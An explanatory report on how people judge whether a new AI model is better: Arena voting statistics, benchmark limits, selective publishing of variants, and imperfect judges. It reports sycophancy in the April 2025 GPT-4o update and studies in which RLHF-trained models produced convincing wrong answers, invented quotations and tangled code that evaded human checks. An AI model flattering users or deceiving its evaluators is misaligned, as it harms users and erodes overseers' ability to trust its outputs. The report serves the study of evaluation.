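# How people judge whether a new AI model is better, and the risk of leaving that judgement to AI

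## What it means to say that one model is better than another

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions, write prose and produce computer code on request. Developers replace these models often. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched in 2026 up to 18 November, twelve of them in the final six weeks.

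Developers present each new model as an improvement on its predecessor. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it published a table in which the model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, against 62.3% for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the same table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on another test, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects these figures and warns that they are vendors' claims, not independent tests. Such claims need checking. In this report, a judge is the person, panel of experts or AI that decides which of two outputs or models is better.

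### How a successor comes about

Training begins with a base model, which learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does after that. Its staff train the base model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and try small changes to the training. OpenAI tests many of these changes separately and then combines them in one candidate. If the candidate passes review, OpenAI releases it to users as the successor.

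Somebody has to judge at four points on this path. One is during reinforcement learning, when developers decide which outputs deserve reward. OpenAI considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written standard for model behaviour), and whether users like it. People cannot read every response that training produces, so developers build their judgement into automatic signals that rate the responses. The model learns whatever these signals favour, so errors in them affect how it behaves.

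Developers choosing a checkpoint compare versions of one model that may differ only slightly. They can do this with what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI treats these evaluations as a stand-in for usefulness.

OpenAI considers more than scores when deciding whether to release a model. Its experts talk at length with the candidate, and other staff run safety tests. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small share of users the new model and compares their ratings and habits with those of users who still have the old one.

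The remaining decision is whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a level of ability at which it could cause severe harm, for instance by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Outsiders may take part in this decision. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, because the US government had requested time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. Missing a gain in ability at a danger threshold allows a hazardous model to be released, whereas at an ordinary release it only leaves a good model undervalued.

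### Several meanings of "better"

People who call a new model better may mean that it solves more tasks, that they prefer its outputs, or that it behaves more safely. A model can improve in all three ways at once, or in only one or two.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) and went ahead. The rollout finished on 25 April. Over the following weekend it became clear that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts, encouraging their anger and urging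 them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update was an improvement by user preference but a step back by OpenAI's own standard for behaviour. People made both judgements, but they were answering different questions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal holding flattery in check, though this explanation does not come from a controlled experiment. Whatever the cause, the record shows that testers were uneasy about the update while its numbers were favourable. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when A/B results look good.

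A more capable model is also not always more useful. *When will language models be good enough?* includes a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a simple display bug in an app. The model built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. A weaker model with ready-made tools might well have served him better. Safety figures also need careful reading. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did. This helps people who make those requests, but the figure doesn't measure how the model handles illegitimate ones.

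### Three ways to decide

The most direct method is to have a judge, either a person or now often an AI, read the outputs and give a verdict. This works for any kind of output, including essays and proofs, but the verdict is only as reliable as the judge.

Developers can instead compare the output with an answer key, a store of correct answers or automatic tests with which anyone can score a model without understanding the subject. A standard set of questions with such a key is called a benchmark. The engineer Chip Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a computer function that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Feed it 15 and 20, and if it does not return 5, it is wrong. (If it does return 5 it may still be wrong for other numbers, which is why programmers write many tests.)

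People can also put a model's output to use and measure the result. Huyen's examples include a Tetris bot, judged by its score, and a schedule for computing jobs, judged by the energy it saves. She groups test cases and measured results together, considers them the most reliable evidence, and advises using them wherever they exist. In chess, for example, it is easier to see who won than to say how strong a single move was. But many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no such measure.

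All three methods depend on the ground truth, which is the correct answer or the actual result, independent of any judge's opinion. It is easy to confuse with the answer key, but many keys are written by experts, who can be wrong. *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* gives the example of a model that flags a cancer on a scan where doctors see none. Scored against the doctors' labels, the model has made an error. Someone would have to check a year later which patients had developed a cancer that doctors could diagnose to find out whether the model was right and the label should be corrected.

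### Doing, checking and ranking

A person who could not write a good answer may still recognise one, and much of the hope that people can supervise very capable AI depends on this. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines these abilities precisely. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question Q. Doing the task means producing a member of A. Checking means deciding whether a given response r belongs to A. Picking means choosing the correct answer from a list that contains one.

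Anyone who can always tell whether an answer is correct can also pick the correct answer from a list, by checking each option. But someone who can pick the correct answer from a list can't necessarily tell whether a single answer is correct, because the list is guaranteed to contain a correct one. That guarantee matters in practice. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to choose among the options of multiple-choice tests without ever showing it the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, it chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

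Ranking two answers is an even looser test, since both may be wrong. Huyen notes that she may be unable to give a song a score and still know which of two songs she likes more. She also cites Llama 2's developers at Meta, who found in 2023 that people could give useful comparisons even of writing beyond their own ability. But ranking does not show that the preferred answer is correct, so a vote between "yes" and "no" is the wrong way to answer a user who asks whether mobile phone radiation causes brain tumours. Ranking is also easy only when the difference is visible. If both answers look sound but one contains a hidden error, the judge has to check them.

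Checking a task often takes far less effort than doing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Both examples come from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds the examples of code, which can be run, and formal mathematical proofs, which a program such as Lean can check. There is also a mathematical argument for this when a question has exactly one correct answer. Someone who can do the task can check any response by comparing it with their own, but someone who can only check would have to try candidates until one passed, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length.

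When many answers are correct, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. If S is the set of all possible responses and A is the set of correct ones, a person drawing from S at random needs |S|/|A| attempts on average to find a correct response. Producing one therefore gets easier as A grows, but checking may not. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a forum post, gives the example of a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

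Some everyday tasks also take as much work to check as to do, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for people. Sometimes the only check is to do the job again. *Are better models better?* describes asking ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The answers were specific but wrong, and nothing in them showed that they were wrong. Checking them meant looking up the figure in the census table (21,982), which was the whole task.

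An answer key makes answers easier to check, but somebody must solve the problems in advance to write it. Chandak and colleagues measured how well AI judges agreed with a reliable rule-based checker on a set of competition mathematics problems, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) scored 0.72 when it had to decide for itself whether an answer was right. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, nearly four hundred times smaller, scored 0.97 when it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the two matched.

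People disagree about how much the exceptions matter for handing work to AI, and the replies to the forum post cover most of the dispute. One commenter objected that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. A supervisor who receives a program too tangled to check can also send it back and ask for a simpler one. The response was that reviewers do not have to catch every flaw, and that someone who wants to deceive will put the flaw where nobody looks. A further reply suggested that other AI systems could do the looking, since finding a security hole is hard but confirming one that someone has pointed out is usually quick. Another participant remarked that confirming one flaw after another does not show that none is left.

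Which side is right depends on whether the supervisor needs to catch some errors or nearly all of them. Catching a fair share may be enough to choose between two checkpoints, provided the supervisor misses errors at the same rate in both. When deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, one miss may be too many, and there the pessimists have the stronger case.

### A first grader's sums and a doctoral proof

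Huyen observes that most people can tell when a first grader's maths solution is wrong, but few can do so for a doctoral-level solution. People can check a small sum without training by adding the numbers again, but to check a proof they have to follow each step and see whether it holds. According to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), this takes roughly the competence needed to write the proof, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

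For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), researchers collected solutions from three leading models of the time to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. They hired experts, most of them with advanced degrees, to mark every step. Marking 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, including reviews, or over two and a half hours per solution, even though the markers had the official solutions. They found 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. The researchers then gave the same job to 29 AI checkers. The best, GPT-5, averaged about 87% accuracy across correct and incorrect steps. GPT-4.1 scored 56%, where a checker that approved everything would score 50%. The weaker checkers did approve nearly everything. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but it is still worth remembering that checkers that could not find the mistakes passed the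 work as sound.

As models improve, fewer people are qualified to judge them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand describes how test makers relied first on undergraduates, then on doctoral students, and, when those no longer sufficed, on experts in each field. Some institutions still have qualified judges. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. That worked because the judges could still follow the solutions.

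People may be unable to see improvement in a model that is already more capable than they are. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Goedecke imagines models that get steadily smarter. An observer would see rapid progress until the models reached the observer's own level, and then progress would seem to stop, much as a weak chess player would see no difference between engines from the 1980s and today's. A real halt in progress would look the same to the observer. Goedecke had a milder version of this problem with GPT-5, which was poorly received at first in 2025. It took him about three months of real work to conclude that the model was very strong at programming tasks.

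The first question is when human judgement stops tracking real improvement, and how anyone would notice. The obvious remedy is to let AI take over the judging, which raises the second question of what follows if each generation of models helps to decide what counts as an improvement in the next. The Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* starts from the worry that AI will surpass people without our knowing by how much, and discusses a proposal to let AI systems write the test questions. Others would let AI mark the answers, although Huyen notes that if a judge has to be stronger than the model it judges, the strongest model has no eligible judge.

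## Side-by-side voting by people, and how many votes a small improvement needs

People can compare two models without knowing how either works, by reading two answers to the same prompt and saying which they prefer. The best-known place to do this is a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), though mostly critical of the site, described it as the de facto standard for comparing AI models.

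### From one vote to a rating

A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models. Their answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site records the result as one battle. Because visitors write the prompts, the questions change as people find new uses for the models, unlike those in a fixed test.

Voters who can't see the models' names have to judge the text rather than the maker's reputation. This matters most when users already have strong feelings about a model. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users asked for the old model back, and it was unclear from their complaints whether they disliked the new model's answers or the change itself. Surge, which supplies human ratings of AI output, compared the two models in a double-blind study, where neither the voters nor the people running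 it knew which model wrote which answer.

Voters can identify a model in a blind comparison by asking its name. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site removes votes from such conversations, which make up less than 4% of the total. It also removes about 10% of votes because they repeat the most common prompts, and it excludes users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

The site then has to turn the remaining votes into a ranking. Raw win rates would mislead, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead gives each model a rating, using a statistical method that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The method assumes that a single number captures each model's strength, and that the gap D between two ratings fixes the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote:

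win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A computer then searches for the ratings under which the votes people cast would have been most likely. The scale, called Elo, comes from chess. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, a gap of 100 points gives the stronger one a 64% chance, and a gap of 400 points gives it 91%. The formula also works backwards, so if model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B, A is about 100 points ahead. If B is in turn 100 points ahead of C, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

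The assumption that each model has a single overall strength is only roughly true, since a model may be good at code and poor at writing letters. Arena therefore also publishes rankings by type of task. In spring 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through, and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. It added terms to the calculation to account for both effects.

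### The gap at the top

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, tracks the rating of each company's best model. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117. The previous year's edition put the top four about 97 points apart. By March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of each other: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481.

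The report also gives some rating gaps as percentages. For example, the best model with secret weights led the best downloadable one by 49 points, or 3.4%. These percentages mean little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink them without changing any predicted vote. A 49-point lead is easier to understand as an expected win rate of 57%.

On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 427 text models, rated on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. All fifteen came from Google, Meta or Anthropic, so the fourth company's best model must be at least 34 points behind the leader. By this measure the companies have stopped converging since March.

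Successive models from one company can be very hard to tell apart on this list. Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena added in February, had 1,503 points at its high setting. Claude Opus 5.5, which arrived in September, had 1,507. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 had 1,504, 1,502 and 1,502, although the settings differ between versions. Fable 5.2 ranked slightly below Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic's launch table put it well ahead on a programming test. These results may not conflict, since Arena describes its text ranking as a measure of everyday chat. The ratings are consistent with Fable 5.2 being better only at work that chat voters seldom ask for, better at chat in ways that voters can't see, or no better at chat at all.

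### The arithmetic of a small margin

Two identical models will rarely split the votes exactly in half. A developer therefore needs enough votes to tell a real preference from luck, and Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many. Let the win rate be the share of voters who prefer the successor, leaving out ties. The margin δ is the win rate minus 0.5. The number of decisive votes (votes that pick a winner) that a developer needs is then about

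n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The constant depends on two choices. Lee accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when the models are equal, and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 90% power. With n votes, luck typically moves the observed win rate by 0.5/√n. To meet both conditions, the margin must be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 times that. Solving for n gives the formula. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of votes needed.

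A developer can combine this with the rating formula. For a gap of 25 points, 10^(−25/400) is 0.866, so the win rate is 1/1.866, or 53.6%. The margin is 0.0359, and 2.63 divided by its square is about 2,040. The same steps give the other rows:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 130 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 515 |
| 25 points | 53.6% | about 2,040 |
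| 10 points | 51.4% | about 12,700 |
| 1 point | 50.1% | about 1,270,000 |

When the top four companies were within 25 points of each other, confirming by direct comparison that the first was ahead of the fourth required more than 2,000 votes. First and second place can be much closer. In the software category on 22 November, Arena (2026) showed Gemini 4 Carbon leading the runner-up by 1,549 to 1,548. Confirming a true one-point lead would take about two-fifths as many votes as the 3.1 million that people have cast in that category for all models together.

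These numbers apply to two models that are compared directly. Many pairs on Arena rarely are, and their ratings depend on opponents they have in common. If two models are each compared only with a third of similar strength, each needs about twice the number of votes in the table, because the errors of the two comparisons add up. A public site with millions of votes can collect enough for established models, but new ones start with few. In July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to battles between rarely seen models, and warned that this would widen the margins of error and produce more ties in the ranking. Stanford HAI found in early 2026 that the uncertainty ranges of many of the top fifteen models overlapped.

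Lee's count is also a best case, because it includes only decisive votes and assumes that votes are independent. Voters declare ties more often when models are close, and the median tie rate in Lee's closest Arena pairs was 21%. At that rate, a developer would have to show about 2,600 pairs of answers to collect 2,040 decisive votes. Lee calculates that a correlation of only 0.001 among all votes would raise the requirement for a five-percentage-point margin from 1,051 votes to more than 10,000. Lee found no sign of such correlation on Arena, where almost every vote for a given pair of models came from a different prompt. A company that asks a few dozen employees to vote hundreds of times each has more reason to check for it.

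### How common near-ties are

Lee calls a pair of models a near-tie when the win rate is between 40% and 60%. Among 34 pairs of chat models with at least 200 decisive votes each, six (17.6%) were near-ties. Their median margin was 7.2 percentage points, and telling two models apart at that margin takes about 500 votes. Most of the other pairs were easy to separate, and the median pair needed only 26 votes.

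For code, Lee used votes from BigCodeArena, a similar site where people can run the two programs before choosing. Of 66 pairs, 27 (41%) were near-ties, and the median near-tie needed about 1,360 votes. Lee's explanation is that running a program shows whether it works, but voters also care about its readability, speed and interface. The shares for code and chat are not directly comparable, because Lee counted code pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, and with ten votes the observed win rate can easily be off by 15 percentage points. Near-ties are common when people judge code, but these figures do not establish that code is harder to judge than chat.

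A 60% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 70 points. The top fifteen models on Arena's text ranking are within 34 points of each other, so every pair among them is a near-tie by Lee's definition. Developers who compare the strongest models of late 2026 through everyday chat therefore need the most votes to tell them apart.

### Spending the votes more cleverly

Since votes cost money, a developer might try to collect most of them on the types of prompt where the models differ most. Lee tests a two-stage version of this, in which the developer collects a few votes on every type of prompt and then collects the rest on the types with the largest margins.

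Whether this works depends on how the difference is spread across types of prompt. Lee shows that the evidence in a vote grows with the square of the margin on that type of prompt. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and a successor wins 70% of votes on one type and 50% on the other nine. A developer who finds that one type and collects every vote there gets ten times as much evidence per vote as one who spreads votes evenly. If the successor instead wins about 56.3% of votes on every type, evenly spread votes give the same average evidence as in the first case, but no type gives more than the others, so any votes used to look for a better one are wasted.

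Lee also proves that when nobody knows in advance where the difference lies, no plan does substantially better in the worst case than giving each type votes in proportion to how common it is. A plan that neglects one type would fail if the difference lay there. Lee then tested the two-stage plan by replaying votes from earlier comparisons. On Arena, it did not help on average and sometimes did harm. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks and written marking criteria, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, but most pairs gained nothing. Even when the plan succeeds, it may show only that the successor is better on one type of prompt, and the successor may be no better on the others.

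Changing the prompts is more promising. When Lee drew 100 votes per pair of models each from MT-Bench and Arena, the typical difference between models stood out about one and a half times as clearly on MT-Bench. Lee attributes this to more consistent preferences, because the preferred model in a given pair changed more from one prompt to the next on Arena, where the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high. The better model wins more regularly on well-chosen prompts, so each vote gives more information.

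Other figures in the paper fit this less well. The median margin was 32 percentage points on Arena and 29 on MT-Bench, so curated prompts did not consistently produce larger margins, and the MT-Bench data covered only 15 pairs. Still, in November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking based only on the most demanding 5.5% of its users' prompts, which it says separate models more sharply.

A developer who picks demanding prompts learns sooner which model handles those prompts better, but learns less about ordinary use. Lee warns against using margins from a curated set of prompts to plan a vote on open-ended ones, because the plan would then call for too few votes.

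### What an inconclusive vote leaves open

Suppose a developer collects 500 votes and the successor wins 255 of them, or 51%. The usual 95% range around that result runs from about 46.6% to 55.4%, so the successor might be anywhere from about 24 rating points worse than its predecessor to about 38 points better. The developer could correctly report that the vote found no significant difference, but not that the models are equally good. If the successor really were 25 points better, a test with 500 votes would fail to find a significant difference nearly two times in three.

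Lee therefore recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin, then checking whether the developer can collect as many votes as the formula requires. In Lee's example, the pilot shows a 56% win rate, which requires about 730 votes. A developer who can collect only 500 should report that the test was too small. Publishing the smallest difference that the test could reliably have found also helps. For 500 votes, that is about 50 rating points. To support a claim of equality, the developer needs a range narrow enough to exclude every difference that would matter.

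A pilot that small gives only a rough estimate of the margin. With 50 votes, luck typically moves the win rate by seven percentage points, so a pilot can make a near-tie look like an easy win. Its result is more reliable when it suggests that the full test will need many votes than when it suggests that a few will be enough.

Adding voters to a poll makes the result more certain for the prompts it used, but reveals nothing about other prompts. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and reported that its testers preferred it to GPT-4o. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had helped to found the company, then asked the public to vote on pairs of answers to a handful of prompts, without naming the models. Most votes went to GPT-4o's answers. Lee's finding that preferences on open-ended prompts vary widely from one prompt to another suggests that the result could have been quite different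 with other prompts. OpenAI's comparison had a different weakness, because the company ran it and had an interest in the outcome. The two votes used different prompts and different people, so neither result disproves the other.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can also raise a model's rating without improving the model. For example, it could enter ten identical copies under different names, publish the highest rating and withdraw the rest. Luck gives each copy a slightly different rating. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points above the true value, and the highest of 27 about 20 points above. The published rating is too high even though all the votes are honest, and readers who never see the other ratings cannot correct it.

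Singh and colleagues examined 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that an unannounced Arena policy let a few companies test many variants privately and choose which scores to make public. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants. The researchers also found no guarantee that the publicly ranked model was the one customers could use. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants to improve Llama 4's ranking, and Meta disputed the claims.

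Testing several variants and keeping the best raises a rating more when the variants differ more. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain that large implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck would produce after a few thousand votes. The simulated variants must therefore differ in how much voters like them. Part of the gain is then real, because voters do prefer the chosen variant, but the developer has chosen it to please the voters on this one site.

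Private testing also gives a company more data on what those voters ask and like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Since the test and the training data both came from Arena, the gain shows that the model adapted to Arena, and it may not carry over to other uses. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the ranking and began the study after noticing that Arena showed its own model less often than others. They disclose this, but readers have reason to look for independent confirmation of the estimates.

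The researchers asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, for example at three. In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the public version has collected enough new votes. If a variant's rating was high by chance in private testing, the new votes should bring it back towards its true value. They do less to correct the rating of a variant that the developer selected for its appeal to Arena's voters, because a model that wins on tone or layout will keep winning after release, whether or not its answers are correct.

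## When people prefer the worse answer

Collecting more votes reduces only the random errors in a comparison. When a voter clicks the wrong button or skims an answer, the mistake is as likely to help the predecessor as the successor, so over thousands of votes such mistakes nearly cancel out. Mistakes that most voters make in the same direction remain. If voters tend to overlook the successor's errors or like its layout, collecting more votes only measures their preference for the worse model more precisely.

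Raters' inconsistency does not always average out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of human ratings that developers use for training, and found that the inconsistent raters erred in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These ratings were about values, on which people often have no settled opinion, so ratings of facts may be less affected.

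### What the judge can see

Suppose a judge reads a model's outputs one at a time and marks each as right or wrong. How many they mark as wrong depends on three numbers. The error rate e is the share of outputs that really are wrong. The detection rate d is the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches, and the false rejection rate f is the share of right outputs that the judge wrongly marks as wrong. The visible failure rate V is then

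V = e·d + (1 − e)·f

If a predecessor has e = 0.20, d = 0.7 and f = 0.02, then 200 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the judge catches 140 of them. The judge also rejects 16 of the 800 right ones, which makes 156 visible failures, so V = 0.156. A developer who relies on this judge sees only V and will choose the model with the lower V.

This works surprisingly well if d and f are the same for both models. The formula can be rearranged as V = f + e(d − f), so the difference in visible failure rates is the difference in error rates multiplied by (d − f). If the judge rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones (d > f), the model with fewer errors has the lower V. For example, with a poor judge that has d = 0.3 and f = 0.2, two models with error rates of 20% and 10% have visible failure rates of 22% and 21%. The order is right, but the gap is a tenth of its true size, and the developer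 needs about 135 times as many judgements as with a perfect judge to be equally sure of the order.

The ranking can break when d or f differs between the models:

| Model | e | d | f | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.156 |
| Worse successor with errors that are harder to see | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.115 |
| Better successor with right answers that are harder to follow | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.178 |

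The worse successor makes a quarter more errors than its predecessor, yet the judge marks about a quarter fewer of its outputs as wrong. The better successor makes half as many errors as the predecessor but looks worse to the judge. Less extreme numbers would also produce both results. The worse successor looks better whenever the judge's detection rate on its outputs is below about 0.56, and the better one looks worse whenever the false rejection rate is above about 0.096.

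More judgements make this problem worse. If the judge marks 100 outputs from each model, the worse successor beats its predecessor about 80% of the time. With 500 outputs each, it wins about 97% of the time, and with 2,000 it practically always wins.

Side-by-side votes have the same weakness. If voters prefer an answer with no visible fault to one with a visible fault, and otherwise pick at random, the successor's expected win rate is 50% plus half the amount by which its V is lower than its predecessor's. For the worse successor, this comes to about 52%, a lead of about 14 rating points. Arena's top three companies were separated by less than that in March 2026.

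A developer who sees V fall from 0.156 to 0.115 can't tell from those numbers whether the model is making fewer errors or making errors that are harder for the judge to detect. To find out, someone has to check the judge's verdicts against the ground truth.

### Errors that become harder to see

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this check in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model that developers train to predict human ratings.

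The researchers used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model built from people's ratings of similar arguments. The other model wrote programs. There were too few human ratings of these to build a reward model, so the researchers simulated human judges. People in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

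They then hired people to judge outputs from before and after this training, without saying which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language could run the code and had ten minutes per program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how many wrong outputs the judges caught. They did this for the questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

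| Training signal | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. People approved more of their outputs because they caught fewer of the wrong ones. At first, people caught wrong programs at the same rate as they catch the predecessor's wrong answers in the worked example. In that example, the worse successor would come out ahead if the rate fell to 52%.

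The judges checked the programs written after training as carefully as the earlier ones, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests, but the errors had changed. Before training, the question-answering model often argued inconsistently for a wrong answer, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, it stuck to its choice and backed it with more convincing invented quotations and statistics. The later programs were more tangled, so judges relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the judge find the mistake easily.

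Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and later challenged this explanation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write convincing answers.

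Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, which used the Arena reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges.

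Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said that companies with less computing power commonly cut long texts, and that they had hidden the passage from the reward model on purpose because real people have too little time to check long articles. For the programming task, the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off, and that a limit on length may have rewarded dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

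The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, at least for question answering, but it doesn't undermine the human measurements. Human judges, trying as hard as before, caught far fewer errors in one version of a model than in another. Whatever the cause, this contradicts the assumption that d is the same for both.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The test measured how often the model used misleading language, not how much of it readers noticed.

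### An error that people enjoy

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has led models to mislead people in real products. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-documented example of what such feedback can reward, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes it useful for reporting visible failures. But people who are flattered, or told that their angry plan is a good one, have little reason to click it, and users very rarely detect this kind of error.

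The users in the A/B test therefore had no obvious way to warn the company. OpenAI later concluded that the test didn't have the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. The company gives no figures for the test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update.

The expert testers were in a better position because they judged the model against OpenAI's written standard for its behaviour, not by whether it pleased them. Some felt that something was off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

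Late on the Sunday after the rollout, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. It then took about a day to restore the earlier version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account in May, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to offer a trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, with their known limitations.

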